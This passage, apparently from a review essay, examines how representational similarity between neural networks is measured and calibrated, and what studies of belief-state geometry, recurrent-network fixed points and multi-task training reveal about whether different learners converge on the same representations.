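The inflation affects the two contrasts differently. Suppose one architecture has 100 neurons in the layer we compare, the other has 1,600, and the probe set has 400 inputs. Representations with nothing in common would score about 0.2 between two narrow networks, 0.8 between two wide ones, and 0.4 between a narrow and a wide one. Pairs of the same type then average 0.5 and mixed pairs 0.4, which gives a learner contrast of 0.1 even though the representations don't agree. The world contrast stays at zero because it subtracts mixed pairs from mixed pairs.

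Depth can also inflate the score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs, while two four-layer networks have 16, and the highest of 576 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of 16. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two simulated networks with random numbers, the highest raw CKA was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

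They correct both problems by measuring chance directly. The rows of the two tables match, so that row 7 might hold a picture in one and its caption in the other. Shuffling the rows of one table breaks the match but leaves each network's width and activations as they were. The procedure, called permutation calibration, recalculates the score for several hundred shuffles and finds the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. It then rescales the original score:

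calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

Calibration can change which pair of networks looks more alike. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.33. If the researcher searched over layers for the best score, they have to apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and repeat the whole search, so that the threshold is also based on best scores. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation in the score.

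The test of a world contrast uses a different shuffle, which keeps the inputs matched and exchanges labels between networks. An untrained baseline is still needed, because similar pictures can produce similar activations even in networks with random weights, and calibration counts that as real agreement. In the study by Kapoor and colleagues, training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the earlier half of the layers and by 494% in the deeper half, so a good part of the early-layer agreement existed before training.

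Nearly all of the rest appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to shared input statistics and architectural biases, not to the final solution of the task. The first cause comes from the data and the second from the learner, and the timing doesn't distinguish between them.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues then recalculated the best-known evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

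| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that convergence in global structure largely disappears but convergence in local neighbourhoods is real. They name this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. Even locally, the networks agreed about which inputs were close but not about how close they were. A version of CKA tuned to the exact distances between near neighbours showed no significant agreement for most pairs of networks.

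After calibration, all 204 pairs still agreed more than expected by chance on the global scores too. Better models still tended to agree more, but the trend was weaker, with a correlation of 0.45.

Wider networks may also agree more for another reason. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that independent random numbers may be a poor guide to trained networks, whose activations are highly structured. In its account, networks store many features as directions in a shared space, and wider networks agree more because they have room to represent the same features with less interference. In 30 public models, the directions extracted for individual features did overlap less as width increased. The link between width and agreement may therefore be partly real, though this doesn't undermine the calibration, which uses the networks' own activations.

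### Local against global, or neighbours against distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the local interpretation. Neighbour overlap is local and records only which inputs are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. The two scores therefore differ in both scale and the kind of information they use, and either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other faded.

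To separate them, You and colleagues built a global score that also ignores distances. They link the inputs in order from the closest pair to the farthest, skipping any pair that is already connected. This produces a minimum spanning tree, which connects all *n* inputs with *n* − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the six-town example, A's tree is PQ, QR, RS, ST, TU. C has the same tree and scores 1 against A, while B shares three of the five links and scores 0.6.

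The tree score, calibrated in the same way, was above chance for each of the same 204 pairs of language and vision models, and it generally rose with model size. It ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues next made both scores depend on distance. A shared link counted fully only if its length, relative to the spread of the representation, was the same in both networks. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length cut the link's weight to about 0.39. At that setting, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%.

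A stricter rule inevitably lowers agreement scores somewhat, so the change in their trend with model size is more informative. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and local agreement was 0.91 when distances didn't count and 0.29 under the strictest rule. For global agreement, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.13.

Both papers find that larger or more capable models increasingly share neighbours, but that distances match much less well, even between close neighbours. You and colleagues don't dispute that the CKA trend weakens, but the papers disagree about why. Gröger and colleagues argue that convergence is confined to neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues argue that it extends to how neighbourhoods join up and weakens when distances also have to match.

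However, the tree is less separate from local structure than this argument needs. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The three links that A and B share are all of this kind, while the two links that join one pair of towns to another differ between A and B. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may connect nearby inputs and that the tree captures only one form of global structure. Scoring only the longer links would test more cleanly whether agreement is global.

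### Does a score carry over to other images?

A score also depends on the probe set. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether two vision models with similar representations of one collection of images also have similar representations of another. An earlier version, *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), describes 64 models and 23 collections, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, textures and medical images. Ciernik and colleagues calculated linear CKA for every pair of models on each collection, then correlated the scores from one collection with those from another.

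Across all pairs of image collections, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs of models that are relatively similar on one collection tend to be relatively similar on another, but with many exceptions. Aircraft and two medical collections correlated weakly with nearly all the others. Even when the correlation is high, the similarity scores themselves can be higher or lower on one collection than on another, because the correlation measures only their relative positions.

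The training objective affected this consistency most. Rankings carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They carried over worst when one model had learned to classify labelled images and the other to match images with text. Architecture and size seemed to matter less. The models trained on images with text resembled each other most, so more stable scores did not mean higher ones.

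The study used public models, so the training objective is partly confounded with the training data here too. Only models trained with text used the largest datasets, and every model trained on the large labelled collection ImageNet-21k was a classifier. The published version calls the objective "a crucial factor", which suits this design better than the earlier version's "the most crucial factor".

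Measured agreement also depends on how familiar the networks are with the probes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Kapoor and colleagues tested their image networks on 17 sets of unusual images and found that the early layers stayed closely aligned, while the deeper layers diverged in proportion to how unusual the images were.

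In a factorial experiment, if a town appears often in the sentences about the ring and seldom in those about the line, networks from different worlds may disagree about it merely because half of them have learned it badly. The world contrast would then reflect how often the town appeared rather than where it lies. Each probe should therefore appear about equally often in every world's sentences.

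### Fixing the choices before training

The six-town example shows that the choice of score can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that A and B are different architectures that learned the same road, and that A and C are the same architecture trained on different roads. Neighbour overlap is 1.00 for A and B but 0.33 for A and C, so agreement appears to depend on the world. CKA is 0.28 for A and B but 0.99 for A and C, so agreement appears to depend on the learner. Similarly, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the geometry of their recurrent networks varied with architecture, while the dynamics largely did not.

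Some scores also barely reflect some differences between worlds. Suppose one network represents the twelve-town ring as a perfect circle and another represents the unshuffled line as a straight row. Their overlap, measured on each town's two nearest neighbours, is 0.92 because the line keeps nearly all of the ring's neighbours, but their linear CKA is 0.44. An experimenter who used only neighbour overlap would conclude that the two worlds had produced almost the same representation.

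Before training, experimenters should therefore choose a main score that suits how the worlds differ, and fix the number of neighbours, the layers and the probe set. They should also fix how the activations are prepared, because agreement between models consistently rises when activations are centered and normalized. Reporting both a neighbour score and a distance-based score, each calibrated and computed on more than one probe set, shows whether the conclusion depends on the score or the probe set. In a synthetic world, experimenters can also fit a map from the activations to the latent variables.

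Trying ten scores and publishing the one with the largest contrast inflates the result, just as searching over layers does. To correct for this, anyone who chooses a score after seeing the results would have to repeat the choice in every shuffle of the world labels.

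## Do different architectures learn the same structure from the same source?

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) ran the experiment closest to the ring-and-line design. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, they trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on each of four synthetic sources of letters, for a total of 16 networks. The plain recurrent network rewrites its whole running summary at every step, while the other two kinds, LSTMs and GRUs, have gates that control how much of the summary to keep. All 16 networks learned to predict the next letter in sequences of eight. Because Riechers and colleagues knew exactly how each source worked, they could calculate what an ideal predictor would keep track of and then look for it in every network.

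### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

One source, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a letter at each step. Its next state depends only on its current one, and an observer sees only the letters. Mess3 has three states and three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.90, or moves to either of the other states with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a letter with probabilities that depend on the state it is now in. The first state emits *a* 85% of the time and *b* and *c* 7.5% of the time each, and the second and third states favour *b* and *c* in the same way.

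Even an observer who knows all these numbers has to infer the current state from the letters. The observer's belief state is a list of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Each starts at 1/3. If the first letter is *a*, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the chance that its state emits *a* and rescaling the results to sum to one. This gives 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is *b*, the observer first allows for a possible move between states, then applies the rule again.

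| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after *a* | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Times the chance of emitting *b* | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after *ab* | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

A single formula covers both steps:

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the old belief written as a row, η′ is the new one, and *x* is the letter. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a model in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits *x*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the three numbers, and dividing by that total makes them sum to one.

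Older letters still affect the probabilities of the states. After *aab* these are 0.540, 0.423 and 0.037, so the first state is the best guess, whereas after *ab* the second is. A letter's influence fades with time but never quite disappears, so no fixed number of recent letters is enough for perfect prediction.

### A shape known before training

Because the three probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, which anyone can compute from the matrices without training a network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this shape. They fitted a linear map from 64 of its activations to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed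 the fractal. A map fitted on only 20% of the data also worked well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

Riechers and colleagues added three sources that no finite-state hidden Markov model can reproduce. The Bloch Walk emits four letters, and a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it. A belief about it is a point in a disc, so two numbers summarise any sequence. The FRDN process has two letters and needs a quantum system with three levels. No finite quantum system can generate the Moon process, but a more general matrix model with three dimensions can.

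"Quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the compact description; the letters are ordinary data and the networks are ordinary programs. A network's activations are effectively real numbers, so they can represent a point in a disc as easily as a point in a triangle.

### Sixteen networks and two comparisons

For each network, Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of all four layers to the true beliefs. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of map from an untrained network to the true beliefs, and from the trained network to the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three letters. They report that the first fit was much better than either comparison for all four architectures on every source.

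For the Bloch Walk, the error for the transformer and the LSTM fell by more than 80% from its untrained level as the prediction error fell. The fit to the three-letter approximation stayed poor. Riechers and colleagues also checked whether the fitted maps preserved the angles between pairs of beliefs. The table shows how much of the variation in these angles the maps captured (R²) in transformers and LSTMs.

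| Source | True beliefs | Three-letter approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Riechers and colleagues conclude that belief geometry is universal across architectures. That is a large claim to base on one network for each combination of architecture and source, all trained with the same random seed. Among these networks, 24 pairs share only the source, 24 share only the architecture and 72 share neither, but no pair differs only in its seed, so we can't tell how much a second LSTM trained on Mess3 would differ from the first. The transformers for FRDN and Moon were also trained on only one-eightieth as many sequences as the other networks, because smaller batches worked better for them, so for those two sources the amount of training varies along with the architecture.

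The study also measures how well each network recovers the calculated beliefs, not how well the networks agree with each other, so it yields neither a world contrast nor a learner contrast. A world contrast would be hard to calculate anyway, because the sources use alphabets of different sizes and only Mess3 and Moon could share a probe set. But the trained networks are public, so anyone could measure the agreement between architectures on each source without training more networks.

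### How much of the linear layout needs explaining?

A network that predicts well has to retain whatever in the sequence bears on the future, and the belief state contains exactly that information. All four architectures predict well, so finding the information in each of them is expected. The more interesting result is that a linear map can recover it, since a network could also encode it nonlinearly.

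However, some of this linearity follows from how networks produce their predictions. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is *a* equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and similar formulas hold for *b* and *c*. The matrices of the Bloch Walk and Moon also give linear formulas, and in all three sources the next-letter probabilities fully determine the belief. A network computes the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant, as a linear function of its last layer, so the last layer of any good predictor must contain these logarithms in linear form, whatever its architecture.

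How close this comes to containing the beliefs depends on how much the logarithm curves over the range of probabilities. In the Bloch Walk, each letter's probability stays between 0.18 and 0.32. Over that range, the difference between the logarithms for two opposite letters is linear in the belief to within about 3%. Almost any network that predicts the Bloch Walk well would therefore pass the test in its last layer, although a transformer rescales its activations just before the final step, which weakens the argument a little. In Mess3, the probabilities run from about 0.12 to 0.77, and the curvature is much larger. The midpoint of that range is 0.30 on a logarithmic scale but 0.445 on a linear one. The good linear fit for Mess3 is therefore better evidence about the networks than the equally good fit for the Bloch Walk.

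FRDN has only two letters, so the prediction for the next letter is a single number. The belief takes three, so the output can't force the whole belief into linear form. However, FRDN produces too few distinct beliefs to be a strong test. Every *a* returns the belief to the same point, whatever came before, so the belief depends only on how many *b*s have followed the last *a*, or on the number of *b*s so far if there has been no *a*. Sequences of up to eight letters produce at most 16 different beliefs, and the map has 256 activations to work with. If a network merely kept those 16 cases apart, a linear map could place them almost anywhere, just as it could with the twelve towns. A good fit therefore shows that the networks count the *b*s, but is weak evidence of how they arrange the counts.

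The 2024 study by Shai and colleagues included another source of this kind. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit. In a transformer trained on this source, the last layer alone did not contain the belief geometry, but all the layers together did. After the linear map, distances between points followed the distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The transformer had kept information that was useful for later predictions but not for the next one. Because there are only 36 beliefs, though, this is again better evidence about what information the transformer keeps than about how it arranges that information.

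Riechers and colleagues offer a reason why the linear layout is special. If one belief is a weighted average of two others, then every prediction from it, however far ahead, is the same weighted average of their predictions. The arrangement is a property of the source and doesn't depend on which of many equivalent models we use to describe it. This explains why there is one natural arrangement to look for, but not why gradient descent, which trained all 16 networks, should produce it.

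### The marks that attention leaves

A better test of layout is to examine the activations without fitting them to the belief states. Principal component analysis does this by finding the directions in which the activations vary most. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) applied it to one-layer transformers trained on several versions of Mess3. The belief fractal appeared in the leading directions of the final activations, with at most a slight rotation needed to line it up. No fitted map produced the fractal, so its layout came from these networks themselves.

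Halfway through the layer, however, the analysis showed a different fractal. In a transformer layer, attention first gathers information from earlier positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Exact updating has to take the letters in order because each letter's effect depends on the belief before it. In the worked example, the *b* in *ab* raises the probability of the second state by 0.48, but the *b* in *aab* raises it by only 0.36, because after two *a*s a *b* is more likely to be a stray letter from the first state.

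Attention in a single layer collects from all the earlier positions at once and can't make this adjustment. Piotrowski and colleagues found that it uses a simpler rule, starting from equal probabilities and adding a separate correction for each letter, based on what that letter would imply if it were the only one seen. The correction for a letter *n* steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, where *x* is the probability of moving to one particular other state. With *x* = 0.05, as in the example, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.85. The MLP then transforms the resulting fractal into the belief fractal.

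Piotrowski and colleagues used this rule to derive the shape of the intermediate fractal, the decay of the attention weights and the directions of the corrections. The trained networks matched the predicted fractal closely when each state emitted its favourite letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and less closely outside that range. Riechers and colleagues used a version of Mess3 in which this figure was 85%, well outside the range.

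When *x* is greater than 1/3, the source is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to either one of the others. An *a* is then evidence for the first state now, against it one step later and for it again two steps later, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. But attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with one attention head, meaning one set of attention weights, learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed both problems, because the two heads pushed the belief in opposite directions.

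Recurrent networks have no such restriction on sign, so a one-headed transformer would probably agree with them better on sources with a small *x* than on sources with a large one. A crossed design should detect this interaction between world and learner, but an experimenter who tested only one version of Mess3 would miss it. The comparison also depends on the choice of layer, because a transformer's activations just after attention need not resemble anything in a recurrent network, even if both networks end with the same beliefs.

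### A preference for separate parts

In a third study, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested how networks represent a world made of several parts. They ran five small sources side by side, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, and combined the five letters at each step into one code number. There were 432 possible codes. The transformers received only these codes, with nothing to indicate that a code had parts.

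A network could track such a world with one joint belief about all five sources, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or with five separate beliefs of two dimensions each, which take only ten. Because the sources are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information. The trained transformers kept the beliefs separate, even though they had ample room for the joint one. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135, and the directions used for different sources were nearly at right angles.

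Like Piotrowski and colleagues, Shai and colleagues measured how the activations vary, so their result covers how the activations are arranged as well as what information they contain. The preference for separate parts persisted when each source's behaviour depended on the sources before it in a chain, as long as the code contained enough information for an observer to track each source separately.

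To find out whether the preference came from the world or the learner, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the codes with random ones. An observer then can't tell whether a given code reflects the sources or is noise. This shared uncertainty links the five beliefs, so keeping them separate loses information. The transformers still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when noise was rare, but when it was common they later spread into more dimensions and predicted better.

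Transformers therefore have an inductive bias towards separate parts, which outweighs accuracy early in training. Two transformers compared at that stage would agree on a division that the data only partly support.

Recurrent networks share this bias only partly. In every plain recurrent network and LSTM that Shai and colleagues tested, linear maps could recover all five beliefs, and the spread of the activations fitted separate beliefs better than a joint one. Narrow plain recurrent networks concentrated 95% of their variance in ten dimensions, as the transformers did. Wider ones spread it more evenly, and LSTMs did so at smaller widths than plain networks. CKA could still score all these networks as different, even though linear maps would find the same beliefs in them, because it gives most weight to the directions of greatest variance.

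### Comparing recurrent networks by their fixed points

Much earlier, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a similar split in recurrent networks. The networks' geometry varied with architecture far more than their fixed points did.

Fixed points, where a network's activity stays constant, may be stable or unstable. A network with a single neuron whose activation *h* becomes tanh(2*h*) at each step has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. If *h* starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and continues towards 0.96. That point is stable because *h* returns to it after a small disturbance. The point at 0 is unstable because any disturbance grows. The network can store one bit by staying at either −0.96 or 0.96.

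Three of these neurons side by side can store three bits. Together they have 27 fixed points, arranged in a cube. The eight corners are stable and store the eight possible memories. The other 19 points are unstable and lie on the boundaries between memories. Those at the middle of each edge are unstable in one direction, those at the middle of each face in two, and the one at the centre in three.

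The trained networks, which had 64 to 256 neurons, solved the task in much the same way. On the three-bit memory task, their activity traced the corners of a cube, and a representative network had unstable points of all three kinds between the eight stable ones. To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where it came to rest. From this they built a graph whose nodes are the fixed points and whose links give the probability of moving from one to another. The graph shows which memories connect to which, but not distances or curvature. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

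Another task required the networks to produce a sine wave at a given frequency. Each frequency had one fixed point with an oscillation around it, and this arrangement did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function. But the frequencies around the fixed points differed slightly and consistently between architectures. When adding up a noisy signal, plain networks accumulated the total along one direction, while gated networks spread it over many.

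Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because the graphs can be compared only if they have the same number of nodes. This favours the conclusion that fixed points are shared, since the discarded networks, though less than 10% of the total, were the ones that differed most in their number of fixed points.

The geometric score had a worse problem, since it could rank an untrained network above a trained one. In one example, a trained tanh network scored as more similar to an untrained ReLU network than to a trained one that could do the same task.

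### One task, several solutions

Recurrent networks trained on the same task can have different fixed points. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 plain networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks and found several distinct solutions to each. In one task, the network receives two pulses, 20 to 50 steps apart, and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks went through the same series of states in both intervals, while others used a separate series for each.

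All the networks did well on the intervals they had trained on, so Turner and colleagues tested them on intervals outside that range to reveal the difference. One network went into a steady oscillation between the pulses, and another produced its answer before the second pulse arrived. Turner and colleagues then reduced each network to a graph of how its state changes between pulses, and four kinds of graph accounted for 93% of the networks.

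Turner and colleagues repeated this task with GRUs and LSTMs. Some solutions appeared in all three architectures, but in different proportions. One was the most common solution among GRUs but rare or absent among the plain networks. They concluded that architecture "biases, but does not determine the solution". The starting weights also matter. In a much simpler task, they trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from one state to another by a deadline. Depending on their starting weights, the networks came to rest near the target, circled past it indefinitely or passed through it once on the way to somewhere else.

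Turner and colleagues suggest that the 2019 study found more agreement because its tasks required an informative output at every step. Their own tasks required one only at the end, which lets networks reach it in different ways. When they tried one of the 2019 tasks, the networks differed in degree but not in kind. Still, they present this explanation as a conjecture, and they did not run an experiment that varied only the timing of the output.

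If the conjecture is right, next-letter prediction should produce a lot of agreement, because it requires a full set of probabilities after every letter. Some of the apparent universality across the four sources of Riechers and colleagues may then come from the objective. Their transformers also can't be compared with the recurrent networks on longer sequences, the test that separated Turner's networks, because the transformers have no positions beyond the eighth letter.

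### Shared beliefs in dissimilar activations

Riechers and colleagues found the same geometry in every architecture, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that geometry depends on architecture. Although both studies allowed linear transformations, their results can be reconciled because their methods take different amounts of the activations into account. Riechers and colleagues looked for two or three particular dimensions, and their maps could ignore everything else. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a score called SVCCA, which keeps the directions that hold about 95% of the variance, matches them between networks as well as possible, and averages the correlations.

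Like CKA, SVCCA can give a low score even when the belief state is recovered perfectly. If two of ten equally strong directions carry the belief state and match perfectly, and the other eight are unrelated, SVCCA gives 0.2. Both results can therefore be correct, because networks can share a summary of the source and differ in most of the rest of their representations.

The relevant result depends on the hypothesis. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that learners arrive at the same summaries, and it is compatible with any amount of unrelated activity around them. Belief states support that prediction, at least for sources where the output does not already force the result. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns the similarities between inputs across the whole representation, so the eight unrelated directions count as disagreement. Shared fixed points support a claim about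 how networks carry out a task, but Turner's networks show that this too can differ between networks that give the same answers.

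## Do the task and the learner's assumptions change what is learned about one world?

Riechers and colleagues trained every network to predict the next letter. Park's city experiment varies the task and keeps the world and the architecture fixed. Its networks are small six-layer transformers that learn to predict questions about the cities, and the answers, one character at a time. The cities' code numbers are random, so a network can learn where a city lies only from the answers.

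### Seven kinds of question about one map

Four of the seven tasks have numerical answers: the distance between two cities, the perimeter of a polygon, the area of a triangle and the size of an angle. The answer to a compass question is one of eight directions. "Inside" questions are about whether a city lies within the outline of several others, and "crossing" questions are about whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others.

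Each kind of question leaves some features of the map undetermined. If every city moved the same distance east, all the answers would stay the same. If the map became twice as wide and half as high, every triangle would keep its area, but most distances would change. The table compares what each task leaves undetermined with how Park's single-task networks arranged the cities.

| Task | Changes to the map that leave the answers the same | Arrangement in the network |
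|---|---|---|
| Distance | Shifting, turning, mirroring | Threads |
| Perimeter | Shifting, turning, mirroring | Often a sheet |
| Angle | Shifting, turning, mirroring, resizing | Often a sheet |
| Triangle area | Shifting, turning, mirroring, any stretch or skew that keeps areas | Arcs |
| Compass | Shifting, resizing | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Shifting, turning, mirroring, resizing, any stretch or skew | Diffuse cloud |
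| Crossing | Shifting, turning, mirroring, resizing, any stretch or skew | Not learned |

For every task except crossing, a fitted linear map could recover the cities' coordinates from the activations almost perfectly. These six kinds of network all encoded the coordinates, but in different ways. In layer 5, CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, and even networks that differed only in their seed could be quite dissimilar.

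The distance networks were the least similar to the others. This would be surprising if agreement depended on how much a task reveals about the map, because distances determine the map up to translation, rotation and reflection, and CKA ignores all three.

Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once. Agreement between networks with no task in common now averaged about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Adding a third task made little difference in those layers, though agreement in layer 3 kept rising. Among networks with the same two tasks and different seeds, the lowest score was 0.89, so changing the tasks reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the seed did.

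These scores are far above chance, since unrelated random activations would score only about 0.05 with 256 activations per city and about 4,500 probe cities. A more serious worry is that every network saw the same code numbers and might have grouped the cities by their digits. But the networks that failed at crossing saw those digits too, and their agreement with the others was close to zero.

Crossing became learnable when Park paired it with any other task. Park guesses that the network first learns usable coordinates from the easier task and can then apply them to crossing. The other tasks a network is learning can therefore change what it learns from the same set of examples.

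### Do extra tasks reveal the world or narrow the choice?

Huh and colleagues predicted that more tasks would make networks converge, and Park calls the result partial evidence for their argument. A second task might produce this result by giving the network new information about the map, or by ruling out some of the ways the network could arrange a map it already has.

One task was usually enough to recover the coordinates, which favours the second explanation. Extra tasks mainly changed the layout. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the map was visible in the directions of greatest variance, without any fitting to the true coordinates. More training on one task would probably not have had the same effect, because the single-task layouts settled within roughly the first 15% of training and then barely changed while accuracy kept improving.

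However, the design can't show that narrowing the choice of representations leads networks to the structure of the world. All the networks learned the same map, so the experiment doesn't compare different worlds. They also shared an architecture, as Park acknowledges, and training on two tasks might push any transformer towards the layout that is easiest for transformers to learn.

A second world would provide the missing contrast. It would be easy to add by assigning the same coordinates to the code numbers in a different order and training another set of networks.

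Separating the two explanations requires another control. Each network could learn one map task and one task about an invented property of the cities, different for each network. The second task would add to the network's work without revealing anything about the map. If the parts of the networks' representations that hold the map still became more alike, the number of tasks would matter more than what they reveal about the map.

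The number of distinct questions also needs a control. Every network saw 42 million questions in total, but each task supplied only one million distinct ones, so a network with two tasks saw twice as many different questions as a network with one, each half as often. Park credits task diversity and not just data quantity, but testing this would require a network trained on two million distinct questions from a single task. The averages also come from comparing networks with the same seed, so the networks in each pair probably started from the same weights. This may have raised all the scores, but it can't explain why agreement rose with the number of tasks.

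A network with a common layout may also fail to use it for new facts. When Park taught the seven-task network about the invented Atlantic cities using pairs of tasks, the results were worse than expected whenever one of the pair was distance. A linear map fitted to the old cities then misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as after training without distance questions. A network that had learned the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others. Distance, the task with the most unusual geometry when learned alone, thus still behaved differently in a network that had learned all seven tasks.

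### The same pictures with different labels

Networks can also make the same choice when the task leaves that choice open. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used generated pictures of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. It trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the three features. After training, a linear classifier could identify that feature from the activations more accurately than before, and the other two less accurately, though still above chance.

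In some of the experiments, two features always occurred together, so either one was enough to predict the label. Both architectures relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. Before training, colour was already the easiest feature to read from the activations and texture the hardest. Two architectures could therefore both rely on colour even though shape predicted the labels equally well.

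Adding a task didn't always change much either. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature most resembled networks trained on the easy one alone. Trained networks also resembled an untrained network more than networks trained on another task. This is less surprising if they all started from the same weights, as in the paper's experiments on reading out features, because each would have moved away from that starting point in its own direction.

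Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tried to separate the effect of shared tasks from that of shared training examples. In one set of experiments, two networks learned the same classes and shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples. Agreement between the networks generally rose with the fraction shared. Even networks with no examples in common learned from the same source, so the rise measures the effect of sharing examples beyond that of sharing a source.

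The effect of shared tasks is harder to isolate because networks with more classes in common usually have more images in common too. Li and colleagues therefore built ColorShapeDigit800K, a collection of pictures that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks are trained on the same pictures, with only the labels differing.

| Labels for the two networks | Number of classes | Task overlap |
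|---|---|---|
| Shape for one, digit for the other | 8 and 10 | None |
| Two attributes each, one in common | 80 and 80, or 80 and 100 | Half |
| Shape, digit and colour for both | 800 and 800 | Complete |

CKA rose with the overlap, and this time shared pictures can't explain the rise. But the tasks also became more detailed. A network that sorts pictures into 800 classes has to encode all three attributes, while one that sorts them into eight shapes can discard most of the information in them. The experiment lacks a comparison between two networks that both learn only the shapes. Their tasks would overlap completely but have only eight classes, so their CKA would show whether overlap or detail matters more.

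To compare the causes, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the amount of overlap and the CKA score. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. Mutual information measures how well the overlap predicts the score, not how much the score changes, so these values don't show that tasks matter more than examples. Mutual information would be higher if CKA rose from 0.50 to 0.52 without any scatter than if it rose from 0.3 to 0.9 with a lot of scatter.

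The figures also come from different experiments. The figure for shared tasks comes from one architecture, ResNet18, trained on the synthetic pictures. The other two are averages over image classifiers, language models and networks that compress and reconstruct images, all trained on other data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the change of dataset makes the results less comparable, and that both networks in every comparison had the same architecture. The experiments show that shared examples and shared tasks can each increase agreement, but not which increases it more, or whether either effect would hold between networks with different architectures.

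### Two sets of latent variables, one set of data

Even unlimited data may not determine the latent variables that produced it. Suppose a program draws pictures of a dot whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent standard Gaussian variables. Across many pictures, the dots form a round cloud. A second program stores the dot's positions along the two diagonals and converts them to horizontal and vertical positions before drawing. The diagonal positions are also independent standard Gaussians, so both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, and no network can infer from the pictures which program drew them.

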